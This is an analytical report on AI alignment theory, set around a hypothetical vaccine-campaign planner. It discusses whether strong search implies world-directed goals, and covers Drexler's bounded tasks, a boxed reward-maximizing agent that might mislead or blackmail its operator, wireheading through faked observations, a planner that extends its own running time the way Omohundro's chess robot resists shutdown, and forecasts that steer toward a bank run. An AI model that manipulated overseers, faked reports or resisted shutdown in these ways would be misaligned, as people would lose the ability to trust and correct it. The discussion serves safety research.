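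Yudkowsky attributes the danger to strong search, whereas Veedrac attributes it to being extremely good at general tasks, which makes dangerous options available. The only search Veedrac's story requires in the model's history is its training, so the story supports the conclusion about dangerous outputs without a planner that compares plans. It is still a thought experiment, and it assumes that the program would work well enough to start improving itself.

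A critic of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that readers were applauding a metaphor nobody had examined closely. The critic took the post to imply that agency has nothing to do with optimization power, and called this clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. The critic has a point, because a system that gets results despite many different obstacles already behaves much like an agent. Veedrac also concedes that the planner's aims make a practical difference. The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it, which Veedrac says would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it.

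### Chess, cancer and the galaxy

In a comment under Arnold's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" in Wentworth's argument with other tasks. In order, the full list was:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
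- taking over the United States
- solving the alignment problem
- taking over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo thought it very likely failed for writing the poem and guessed that it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it held for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess. Humans need a lot of initiative to cure cancer, but evolution did little to prepare them for abstract thinking, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. Ngo also found it suspicious that the line Yudkowsky drew seems to fall between what most people can do and what Einstein could do.

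The Riemann hypothesis doesn't divide the two sides much, because Yudkowsky had also counted pure theorem-proving among the less dangerous uses of AI.

One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, and founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely connected to the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold, but thought some tasks were surely above it. The commenter argued that an AI has to outwit its competitors to build a real product in an established industry, and that an AI doing this would be close to realizing it could outwit people in general. Soares argued separately that plans for very large tasks have to contain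 a reasoner of their own.

Others pointed out that even playing chess is unsafe if the optimizer is powerful enough, because it might drug its opponent or fortify its servers so that nobody could switch it off. Ngo agreed, but thought the relevant question was how agent-like the first AI able to do each task would be, because people could use that AI without building more dangerous ones. Humans took over the world without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution had made them better at building civilizations than at mathematics. An AI might have the opposite strengths and be very good at science but bad at taking over. Ngo expected this argument to fail once systems became general enough to take over even though it was not what they were best at.

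In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that chess programs are safe because they search only over board positions and their programmers can specify exactly what counts as winning. If a general system that knows about the outside world gets the same task, its options include tampering with its opponent's drinking water, and "win the game" no longer captures what its users meant. On this account, the danger depends less on the task's difficulty than on how much of the world the search covers and how well the objective describes what people care about in it. Curing cancer could therefore be safe or dangerous. The commenter thought a specialized AI might find a cure if someone can pose the problem in a domain small enough to specify the goal completely.

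## Drexler's reply: optimizing within a bounded task

In 2019, two years before Yudkowsky's conversations with Ngo, Drexler argued that nearly all practical tasks, like a chess program's, have natural limits or can get them. A planner that works inside such limits could be far more intelligent than any human and still aim at nothing beyond its task. The argument has four premises:

1. Any level of intelligence can serve any goal, so it can serve a goal with limits on time, resources and scope.
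2. Effects beyond those limits add nothing to the score, so the search does not aim at them.
3. If the score also charges for resources and side effects, a stronger search reduces both.
4. The reward used in training guides changes to the system, and the trained system does not seek it.

The first premise comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. People often cite the thesis to warn that a brilliant machine could have a terrible goal. Drexler uses it to argue that intelligence does not make a goal large or lasting, so a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one sentence. This is hard to deny for anyone who accepts the thesis, but it shows only that such systems are possible, not that current methods are likely to produce them.

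### A score that stops on day 30

A formula makes the second premise easier to check. Let v_t(p) be the number of villages that plan p reaches on day t, and let the episode end on day T. The plan's score is

S(p) = v_1(p) + v_2(p) + … + v_T(p).

Suppose an investment gives up k villages before the deadline T and brings in b extra villages on day s, some time after the investment is made. The score changes by b − k if s ≤ T, and by −k if s > T.

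Suppose two of the ministry's trucks spend a week hauling parts for a repair workshop, so the campaign reaches 4 fewer villages. The workshop opens after day 30 and lets the trucks reach 15 more villages in the next campaign. If the score covered both campaigns, the workshop would raise it by 11, and the search would select a plan that includes it. If the score stops on day 30, the workshop lowers it by 4, and the search rejects it. A more intelligent planner would reject it too, because the workshop's benefits would still fall outside the score.

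Drexler applies this reasoning to the five subgoals in Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence: surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A system whose task ends before these could help it would waste resources by pursuing them. Instrumental convergence therefore holds for a wide range of goals but not all, and Drexler thinks Bostrom's own wording implies this.

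The premise guarantees much less when an investment is free. If k is 0 and the payoff comes after day 30, plans score the same with or without the investment, and the search may return either kind. A planner that could secure ten years of cheap fuel for the ministry with one signature would have no reason to sign or to refuse. Drexler claims only that remote effects are unintended, so they could still happen.

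### Charging for the clinic fuel

Charges give the planner a reason to avoid such effects. Drexler recommends scores that subtract something for the resources a plan consumes and for its unintended effects on people:

J(p) = V(p) − c·R(p) − d·E(p),

where V is the value of the result, R the resources used, E the side effects, and c and d the prices that someone sets on them. If the ministry charges the clinics' generator fuel at 10 villages, the third vaccine plan drops from 97 to 87, and the hired trucks win with 90. A charge of 6 would have left the third plan ahead with 91.

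Raising a price never makes the winning plan cause more of the thing it covers. Let plan 1 win at price d₁ and plan 2 at a higher price d₂, and let V now stand for everything else in the score. Then

V₁ − d₁E₁ ≥ V₂ − d₁E₂ and V₂ − d₂E₂ ≥ V₁ − d₂E₁.

Adding the two gives (d₂ − d₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so E₂ cannot be larger than E₁.

Strengthening the search while keeping the penalty fixed has a less certain effect. Suppose a better planner finds a fourth plan that takes only half the clinic fuel, for a penalty of 5, and still reaches 97 villages. It scores 92 and beats the plan with hired trucks, so the stronger search selects a plan that uses clinic fuel when the weaker search did not. A full search does guarantee that no other plan reaches as many villages with the same resources while taking less fuel from the clinics than the chosen plan. Drexler says that optimization will "tend to" reduce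 unwanted consequences, and the third premise is true only with that qualification.

Drexler would also penalize the use of computation, information and planning capacity inside the system, with developers setting the penalties to shape it. A car optimized for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler expected the penalties to similarly remove abilities that AI systems didn't need, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. A planner with no spare capacity for modelling officials would have little ability to manipulate them.

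That expectation now looks wrong. A single language model can translate, write code and plan a route. By 2023, Drexler had acknowledged that he envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas language models provide many services with one general technology. Developers could still charge for abilities that aren't needed, but they have mostly found general models worth the cost.

### Minsky's chess machine

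The hardest example for Drexler's argument is Minsky's machine that turns everything it can get into chess-playing hardware. The difficulty comes from the machine's aim of playing the "best possible" game, because more hardware might always improve the game a little and using it doesn't lower the score.

A deadline alone doesn't solve this. If the repair workshop could open on day 10 and bring in 9 extra villages by day 30, it would raise the score by 5, and the search would favour it. The search would also favour seizing a fuel company's tankers on day 2 if that gained more villages than it lost. The formula counts every gain that arrives by day T, and a more capable planner can find steps that produce gains sooner. People might need years to gain control of a district's fuel. A plan that does it in three days leaves 27 days to use the fuel, so a fixed deadline gives less protection as planners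 become more capable.

Capping the score doesn't remove the incentive to take extra resources either. Suppose a planner gets full marks for reaching 90 villages and has a 95% chance of doing so. It can still raise its expected score by taking extra trucks to make success more likely.

The deadline is more useful as a limit on the planner than on the plan. If the planner's run ends when the ministry receives the document, it has no use for tankers of its own and nothing to gain by objecting when an official strikes them out. But the seizure is still in the document, and someone has to notice it. Drexler asks for limits on space and scope as well as time, along with charges, and in Minsky's example the charges have to provide most of the restraint.

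### Who sets the charges

The ministry penalized the use of clinic fuel because someone thought of the clinics, but suppose nobody thought of the ambulance depot. A stronger search might find a plan that takes the ambulances' diesel, reaches 97 villages and incurs no penalty, so it scores higher than the plan that hires trucks. Penalizing listed harms can therefore push a strong search toward unlisted ones. Penalizing everything heavily is no better, since if each litre of fuel cancels out one village reached, the best plan may be to send no trucks.

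Drexler proposes that developers train models on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would object to, rather than rely on a handwritten list. A design service could then drop options with predictably bad effects, ask the client about doubtful ones, and report the risks of the rest. Such a model would probably flag the ambulances. But a strong enough search might find plans that the model wrongly predicts people would accept. Any planner that relies on predicted approval has this problem.

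### Reward and utility

The fourth premise is about reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, an algorithm gives a system's attempts a numerical score called reward and adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers sometimes treat reward as the trained system's utility, as if the system were trying to get it.

Drexler gives several reasons not to treat training rewards as an agent's utilities. The training algorithm is separate from the agent it produces, and in the standard setup the finished agent learns nothing by acting. Utilities also belong on one scale, so that an agent can add and compare them. But when DeepMind trained agents to play several Atari games, the researchers could not simply add up rewards from different games, and had to keep adjusting them to provide useful learning signals. Developers also often reward steps toward a goal, and these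 rewards do not measure the value of achieving it.

These points show that being shaped by rewards doesn't by itself make a trained planner seek reward. They don't show what it does seek, and training on a 30-day score could still produce a system with longer-lasting aims. A bad objective also remains dangerous. Drexler gives the example of a system with full internet access that reinforcement learning drives to maximize the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to bring the price down.

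### An agent in a closed room

Some agents do seek reward, because they are built to choose the actions they predict will earn the most. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) studied how to make such an agent safe. They argue that by default a very capable one would take over the world if it could, so that nobody could interfere with its reward. In a later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), they add that no designer can prevent this by closing every loophole in how the agent earns its reward. Their solution is to remove the agent's motive for taking over.

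The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Its only actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. In an episode of m steps, numbered from 0, the agent at step j maximizes the expected value of

r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1),

and ignores rewards from later episodes. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first and the remaining steps earn 0. By the time the agent's words can affect anything outside, all the rewards it cares about are fixed. The vaccine deadline left 27 days in which to profit from the tankers, whereas here the agent has no time at all to profit from power outside the room.

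However, the agent has to learn how its situation works and could get this wrong. It could model its reward as the number the operator types or as the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit its experience equally well. An agent that believed its reward was the number in memory might trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes the memory.

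To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets an initial probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Tracking outside events while the door is shut should take extra cells, so models that treat the outside world as frozen have an advantage, which grows as β gets smaller.

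The proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The agent's set of possible world models includes the true one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can gain reward by way of the outside world uses more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

From the first assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. From all three assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually plans only with models that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

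This is a strong counterexample to the claim that powerful search requires goals about the wider world. The agent chooses actions by their predicted results and can match a human at any task the operator can reward, yet it ends up with no use for power outside the room. It is much weaker as a practical design. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable", since the agent would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Their safety proof covers only the agent's eventual behavior. For earlier episodes, they argue informally that long before the agent can make elaborate plans about the outside, it will learn that opening the door ends its rewards. Their evidence for the memory assumption, that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, is only loosely related to it.

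Even in a perfect room, the agent can influence the operator. It earns reward for answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because people could find bad answers and improve the procedure, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. They also consider that the agent might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. But the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

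Wei Dai, who commented on an early version, gave an example of a harmful answer. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they require emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, the agent has a reason to say no, because a yes would make the operator leave, ending the agent's rewards. Dai also worried that ideas the agent used to win over the operator could spread outside and do lasting damage. Cohen replied that a catastrophe was less likely because the agent would not be optimizing for such damage. This reply relies on the second premise of Drexler's argument and has the same weakness, since an effect can happen without anyone aiming at it.

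If the ministry used this design, an official would have to grade the vaccine plan inside the room, before any trucks left. The planner would gain nothing by interfering with the campaign afterwards, but it would also have no reason to make the plan work beyond what the official could check. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also commented on the early version, objected that people who relied on answers that only looked good would fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers.

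### Whether valuable tasks can be bounded

Drexler expects practical tasks to have natural limits, because clients want results without undue cost or delay. If the tasks people care about had no such limits, even a safe bounded planner would be little use. He proposes dividing large tasks into bounded ones. In his sketch of an engineering service, one component discusses the project with the client and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. Others generate, simulate and score designs, and a shared library stores earlier results. No component is given the task of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world. He also treats the design of better AI systems as bounded, since it means producing a system for a given task with given machines in a reasonably short time.

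In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. For example, writing his comments required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He also pointed out that systems trained as a whole were already outperforming systems whose parts people had designed.

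The difficulty is greatest for the service that coordinates the others. In the vaccine case, it might have to hire drivers, negotiate contracts and respond to outbreaks over several years. Ngo thought such an overseer would probably need very long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. With a five-year episode, most of the investments that a 30-day score rules out become worthwhile again. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services. If so, their disagreement is about whether that arrangement could compete.

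Competition might also remove people from the process. Ngo gave the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's advice or on another AI's execution of it. The company might then merge its systems into one that makes the decisions, and give it an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But they disagree about how strongly economic pressure favours unbounded goals.

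### From language models to the 2025 essay

In 2023, Drexler argued that language models show intelligence can emerge without goals, and that developers can fit a general model to a narrow task through prompts and further training. But he conceded that, depending on the prompt, the same model can act as an AI with a bounded goal or propose plans for world conquest. In this report's terms, language models are retargetable, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars. Drexler also wrote that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though AI services had made them less valuable.

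*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) puts more weight on where goals come from. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so all their abilities developed to serve those ends. AI developers select parameters, designs and training methods for performance on tasks, and the system's survival is not part of the training objective. The essay therefore also challenges one of Ngo's reasons for expecting AI with open-ended goals, which is that humans have such goals and are the only known example of general intelligence.

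Drexler later revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In both versions, he accepts that AI systems can acquire goals, for example through reinforcement learning, imitating people, or designs that maintain a goal over time. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He adds that a system trained to win a game is not trained to "want" to play it often, or at all.

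The remark is a good reply to Omohundro's example of a chess robot that resists being switched off so that it can keep playing, but only between task episodes, which here are games. A program trained to win earns its rewards in games that someone else starts, and training need never reward it for starting one. But being switched off at move 20 of a game prevents a win. If the program could foresee this and an abandoned game earned nothing, preventing the shutdown would help it win.

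Drexler still considers AI dangerous. In 2019 he warned that people could combine services into dangerous agents, that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it, and that systems which provide what people think they want could still do enormous harm. In his 2025 essay, he treats the last of these as the main danger. Social media algorithms that maximize engagement have caused addiction and polarization without pursuing goals of their own, and Drexler fears that much more capable systems could undermine human judgment and values in the same way.

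*The Resource Frame* also argues that Drexler's opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous autonomous agent, while he needs only to show that some designs avoid this. The closed-room agent would be one such design, at least in theory. But Yudkowsky's claim was about the first very capable systems, so a safe design that nobody builds doesn't refute it. Drexler also claims that survival drives do not emerge by default from current training. That claim does address Yudkowsky's argument, and it depends on evidence about what training produces.

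## Scoring states in a model and caring about the actual world

A planner's search scores M(p), the outcome that its world model predicts for plan p, because the actual outcome occurs only after someone carries out the plan. A planner therefore cannot work like the outcome pump in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, which outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. When the vaccine planner ranks 97 villages above 90, it is ranking two states of its model. Whether it also has a preference about the actual villages depends on what connects the model to them, which the formula for plan search does not specify.

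### The chess engine and the missing pieces

A chess engine steers the game towards checkmate whatever legal moves its opponent makes. If the opponent sweeps the pieces onto the floor, the engine does nothing. Its model contains only the 64 squares, the pieces and the rules, and its candidate set C contains only legal moves. The engine never evaluates physically stopping the opponent, because that option is not in C.

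Soares sees a limited kind of wanting in a chess engine that wins however its opponent moves, because it reliably steers the board into checkmate as though that were its goal. Critics reply that if the engine counts as wanting to win, then we can't infer anything about what a system will do in the real world from the fact that it wants something in this behaviourist sense. If the engine doesn't count, they argue, then a system can make excellent long plans without wanting anything.

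The dilemma is less troubling once we specify which obstacles we mean. The engine's preference for checkmate holds against every legal reply, but not against an opponent who walks away. Still, the critics are right that persistence inside the model is very little evidence of how the engine would respond to obstacles the model leaves out.

The forum post *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many utility functions look like "trying to win" when only legal moves are possible, but only a few of them still do in a room with an opponent and a power switch. Training on legal moves, the post says, does nothing to favour those few. A member of MIRI's staff replied that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that people could list and check them all, not because they lack goals. The post's author thought the narrowness of the training mattered more than the number of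 outputs, and did not expect even a language model that learned to play chess well to want to win.

Both make the same prediction about the swept board. MIRI's worry is about a more general AI that would be as relentless in the real world as an engine is among legal moves. Chess can't settle whether such an AI would be, but it does show how closely behaviour follows the available options. Similarly, a program that played old Nintendo games searched only over button presses, which included pause but nothing involving the power socket. Just before it lost at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused.

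### From a board to a road network to a society

A chess engine's model cannot be wrong about chess, because the programmers gave it the rules that define the game. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) contrasts chess, for which designers can supply a complete model in advance, with the physical world, which is too complex and changeable for that. An engine's "bishop" may represent a wooden piece on someone's table, but the engine plays equally well when there is no physical board.

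When a road network replaces the board, something outside the computer can make a prediction false. The vaccine planner's map lists a valley road as open, and if the river has covered that road, the map is wrong. The objective now begins to refer to real things, but only in a thin sense, because people supply the connection. Surveyors drew the map, and officials read "node 41" as the village at the end of the valley. Nothing in the search itself makes the score about villages. If a factory gave the same program the same coordinates as places to drill holes in a circuit board, the program would return the same route with the same score.

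A third model might contain the whole society, including drivers, clerks who file reports, and a minister who reads them. This doesn't tie the objective any more closely to actual villages. But the road planner had only one number to count, and this model has three that usually agree, which are the doses delivered, the doses the clerk reports, and the doses the minister believes were delivered. A search over plans that involve people can find ways to raise one without the others, so it now matters a great deal which one the objective counts.

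Some people think scientific research could be much like chess. An AI would search for theories or designs with scientific merit and never consider what publishing them would cause. Searching for proofs fits this description well, and proofs can be very hard to find.

Engineering fits less well. To know that a fusion rocket won't crack, an AI has to predict what happens to the metal once someone builds the rocket. The usual reply is that the AI can make this prediction about a hypothetical rocket built by hypothetical engineers. This is Ngo's planner again, which scores M(p) and not the effects of showing p to anyone. Such a planner is at the stage of the road network. Its model can be wrong about how steel behaves, but it doesn't need to include the officials who fund the project.

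The comparison with chess fails in two ways. Running experiments is a task in the real world, as a defender of the comparison conceded. "Scientific merit" also has no formal definition, so in practice people would judge it. An AI that learns from their judgements has a reason to model what they find convincing, which brings its model closer to one of a whole society.

### Reports, model states and villages

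An objective can therefore concern the planner's observations, the states in its model, or what the model represents. An objective over observations scores the planner's future inputs, such as the total in the field team's report on day 30. An objective over states in the model scores the model's description of the outcome, such as the number of nodes that the routes visit. An objective over what the model represents concerns the villages themselves, and the model is only a fallible estimate of them. All three give the same number when the reports and the map are accurate.

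*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an agent can interfere with its own inputs. It describes a "delusion box" that changes observations before they reach the agent, however the agent has programmed it to. It then considers four idealized agents that seek, respectively, reward, a goal defined by observations, correct predictions, and knowledge.

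For the agent that seeks reward, let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where 1 is the maximum. If it tries the box, it expects at least P, because a working box delivers a reward of 1 every time. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most P·r + (1 − P). It therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r).

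An agent that would earn 0.8 by honest means switches once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau give similar arguments, which they don't present as full proofs, that the agents that seek goals and correct predictions also use the box. Only the agent that seeks knowledge doesn't rely on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. A vaccine planner that controlled the radio and had an objective defined over reports would behave like the agent that seeks reward. It would have the radio announce 100 villages and leave the trucks where they are. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat so they could keep stimulating their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

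Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's model of the world rather than from its observations. He drew the idea from everyday life, using the example of an owner whose dogs are out of sight and silent. The owner therefore believes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. Watching a film changes what the owner sees but not that judgement.

The main example has three on-off variables that run through a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that the pattern jumps. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it leaves them alone because it needs to see the two variables to work out the third. If it overwrote them, it would lose track of the jumps, and its guesses would eventually be no better than chance.

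Hibbard points out that the utility in this example strictly refers to a variable in the agent's model, not the one in the environment. The agent still acts as if it cared about the real variable, because its model is uncertain and only real observations reduce the uncertainty. The argument covers two small examples and is not a general proof.

It also depends on which state the objective picks out. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function over states whose value is the reward that appears after any tampering. An agent with that function gets the maximum by fixing its reward at 1, as before. The field team's report is also part of the world, so an objective that counts the villages listed in the report is an objective over world states, and a forged report satisfies it.

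### When the model changes

Unlike an objective over observations, an objective over states in a model can stop applying when the planner learns. The planner may replace its model, and the states that the objective scored may not exist in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to an atom. It can't plan until it settles what its goal means in the new model.

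In a simpler case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for a translation between the two models that lets each predict, as accurately as possible, what the other predicts about movements and observations. A simple search found a good one. The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the middle position corresponds about equally to the old second and third positions. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

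De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it can't handle large models. It also matches structure, which may not be what people care about. Suppose a new survey replaces the ministry's 100 villages with 6,000 households, some of which move with their herds. Several translations might predict truck movements equally well but differ in whether they count a family that left on day 12 as reached.

Scoring observations would avoid the crisis, since a planner's possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal. Designers therefore have to choose between scoring observations, which rewards the agent for faking them, and scoring states in the model, which resists faking but may lose its meaning when the model changes.

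In 2020, Wentworth described a related difficulty, the pointers problem, which exists even if the AI's model never changes. People mostly value things that are part of their own picture of the world and that nobody observes directly. For example, an official wants children to be safe from measles, whatever the tally sheet shows. To give an AI that aim, someone has to find the part of the AI's model that corresponds to "safe from measles", and there may be no exact match. Even a very accurate model doesn't solve this problem, because its accuracy doesn't establish which variables people meant.

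### The flooded road

Suppose the ministry has forbidden the use of clinic fuel, so the best remaining plan uses hired trucks and reaches 90 villages. The river has flooded the valley road, but the world model still treats it as open. The model predicts that a plan sending most of the convoys along that road will reach 99 villages, so the search returns that plan, even though it would actually reach 40.

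With a correct map, the plan would have scored 40 and lost, so the search chose it because of the error. If the map had instead wrongly listed a bridge as broken, a plan that would really reach 95 villages might have scored 50, and the search would have discarded it without anyone noticing the error.

So even if a model's predictions are too low as often as they are too high, its predictions for the plans a planner chooses will mostly be too high. Suppose that every plan really reaches 80 villages, and that each prediction is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. With one candidate plan, the average error is zero. With two, the search picks an overestimate three times out of four, and the average error is 2.5 villages too high. With ten, it picks an overestimate in all but one case in 1,024. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

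Rare but large errors in the model are worse. If one plan in 1,000 depends on a road like the flooded one, a search through 10 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, while a search through 10,000 almost certainly will. A stronger search can therefore return worse plans if the model doesn't also improve. This supports the worry about dangerous plans, but it doesn't show anything about the planner's aims, because neither the planner nor anyone else was aiming at the 40.

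*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This person cares about staying alive as much as anyone does, but that doesn't stop them from acting on a false belief.

### Whether a planner that cared would check

It might seem that a planner that cared about the real villages would at least send a scout to look at the road. Suppose scouting costs enough time to lose one village, and that the convoys can switch to the plan with hired trucks if the scout finds a flood. The best choice then depends on how likely the model considers a flood:

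| Chance of a flood, according to the model | Valley road, no scout | Hired trucks | Scout first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 90 | 98 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 90 | 97.1 |
| 20% | 87.2 | 90 | 96.2 |

Scouting becomes the best choice when the chance of a flood is above 2%. The planner in the table is the ordinary one from the start of the report, except that its model includes some uncertainty and it has one more candidate plan. It sends the scout because doing so raises its expected score. At 0% it doesn't, however much it cares, because its model leaves nothing to find out. Hibbard similarly notes that if the pattern never jumped, the agent with three variables would stop valuing new observations once it had learned the pattern.

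Whether a planner checks is therefore poor evidence about whether it has a lasting concern for villages. Checking does help to rule out some other objectives. Suppose a planner scores plans by the total its own records will show on day 30, and nobody corrects those records unless a scout goes out. Without a scout, the records will show 99. With a scout and a 10% chance of a flood, they will show 98.1 on average, even if scouting uses no resources, so this planner would not send one. If it could edit its map, it would also gain by marking every road as open, whereas a planner that scores villages would predict that the edit delivers no vaccine.

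So a score on model states amounts to a preference about the actual world, in the modest sense of a search criterion, when the planner treats its model as something that could be wrong, revises it as evidence comes in, and applies the same objective to the revised version. A planner can search for plans without doing any of this, but it must do most of it to manage a 30-day campaign through a flood season, unless people do the revising. This supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, because a planner that can handle such a campaign alone will probably have an objective that refers to real villages. That objective may still last only as long as the current request, in which case the planner would have no use for the scout's news if the ministry cancelled the campaign while the scout was on the road.

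## Planners whose world model includes themselves

The vaccine planner runs on a computer in the ministry, and the staff act on what it writes. A model of the campaign that leaves this out will make worse predictions, so a sufficiently detailed one will contain the planner's computer, its documents and its future runs. Candidate plans can then include steps that concern the planner. Suppose the ministry intends to retire the computer on day 12, and the model predicts these results for a campaign with hired trucks:

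| Plan | Villages reached |
|---|---|
| Run the planner once, on day 1 | 90 |
| Run it every evening with new road reports, until day 12 | 91 |
| Run it every evening and keep the computer on until day 30 | 94 |
| The same, with twice the computing power | 95 |

The search returns the last plan. The objective has no term for the planner's survival, so the search scores keeping the computer on just as it would score repairing a bridge, by the number of villages the step adds. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, with a search criterion in place of a lasting goal.

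This result is limited, because keeping the computer on doesn't help after day 30, and wouldn't help before then if a clerk could revise the routes equally well. An official can also strike the instruction to keep it on from the document. Whether the planner has any reason to get the official to keep that instruction depends on how the planner treats its own output.

### Output as a choice, a prediction or an assumption

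A planner can treat its output as a free choice, and one that scores M(say p) does. It then treats an official's likely objection as one more obstacle to plan around.

Alternatively, the model can treat the planner's output as an event to predict, like the weather, and forecast what the planner will write and what will follow from it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this is awkward for a system that must also decide what to write. If the planner is certain that it won't recommend the clinic fuel, that recommendation has probability zero, and the usual formula for predicting its consequences divides zero by zero.

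The main example is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more. Given enough time, it finds a proof that if it takes the $5 it earns $5, and if it takes the $10 it earns nothing. It therefore takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is then true, because in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake. Making the agent sometimes act at random would keep both options possible, but taking an action at random can have different results from taking it consistently.

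In the third treatment, the planner assumes what happens to its output, for example that the ministry has adopted plan p or that nobody has read the answer, and scores what would happen next. The same world model can be used for all three treatments, so including the planner in its own model does not determine what the search optimizes for.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions can have the same problem, because its predictions can affect the outcomes. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and distinguishes two ways they can be good. A prediction is stable if it is the best prediction of the outcomes that follow once people have acted on it. It is optimal if it has the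 smallest error of any prediction, counting each prediction's influence on the outcomes.

The two can differ, as a version of their coin example shows. Suppose that announcing a probability x of heads makes the actual probability 0.6 + 0.2x. Announcing 75% makes the probability 75%, so 75% is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after people hear it. But announcing 83% gives a smaller expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though the probability is then only 77%. The exaggeration reduces the error because it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

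Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example with higher stakes. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, so each would be honest. But an AI that minimizes its expected squared error would forecast 100%. A run then has a probability of 94.6%, and the expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. The AI's objective doesn't mention banks, but it still favours a world with a bank run because that world is easier to predict.

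This depends on treating the forecast as a free choice. Suppose instead that the AI publishes a forecast, observes how often runs follow, publishes that frequency as its next forecast, and repeats. It will end up at an honest fixed point, drifting down to 10% if it starts at 50% and up to 90% if it starts at 70%. Nothing in this process aims at a bank run, but the starting point determines whether one is likely. A later review also titled *Performative Prediction* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data such a forecast produces never contradict it.

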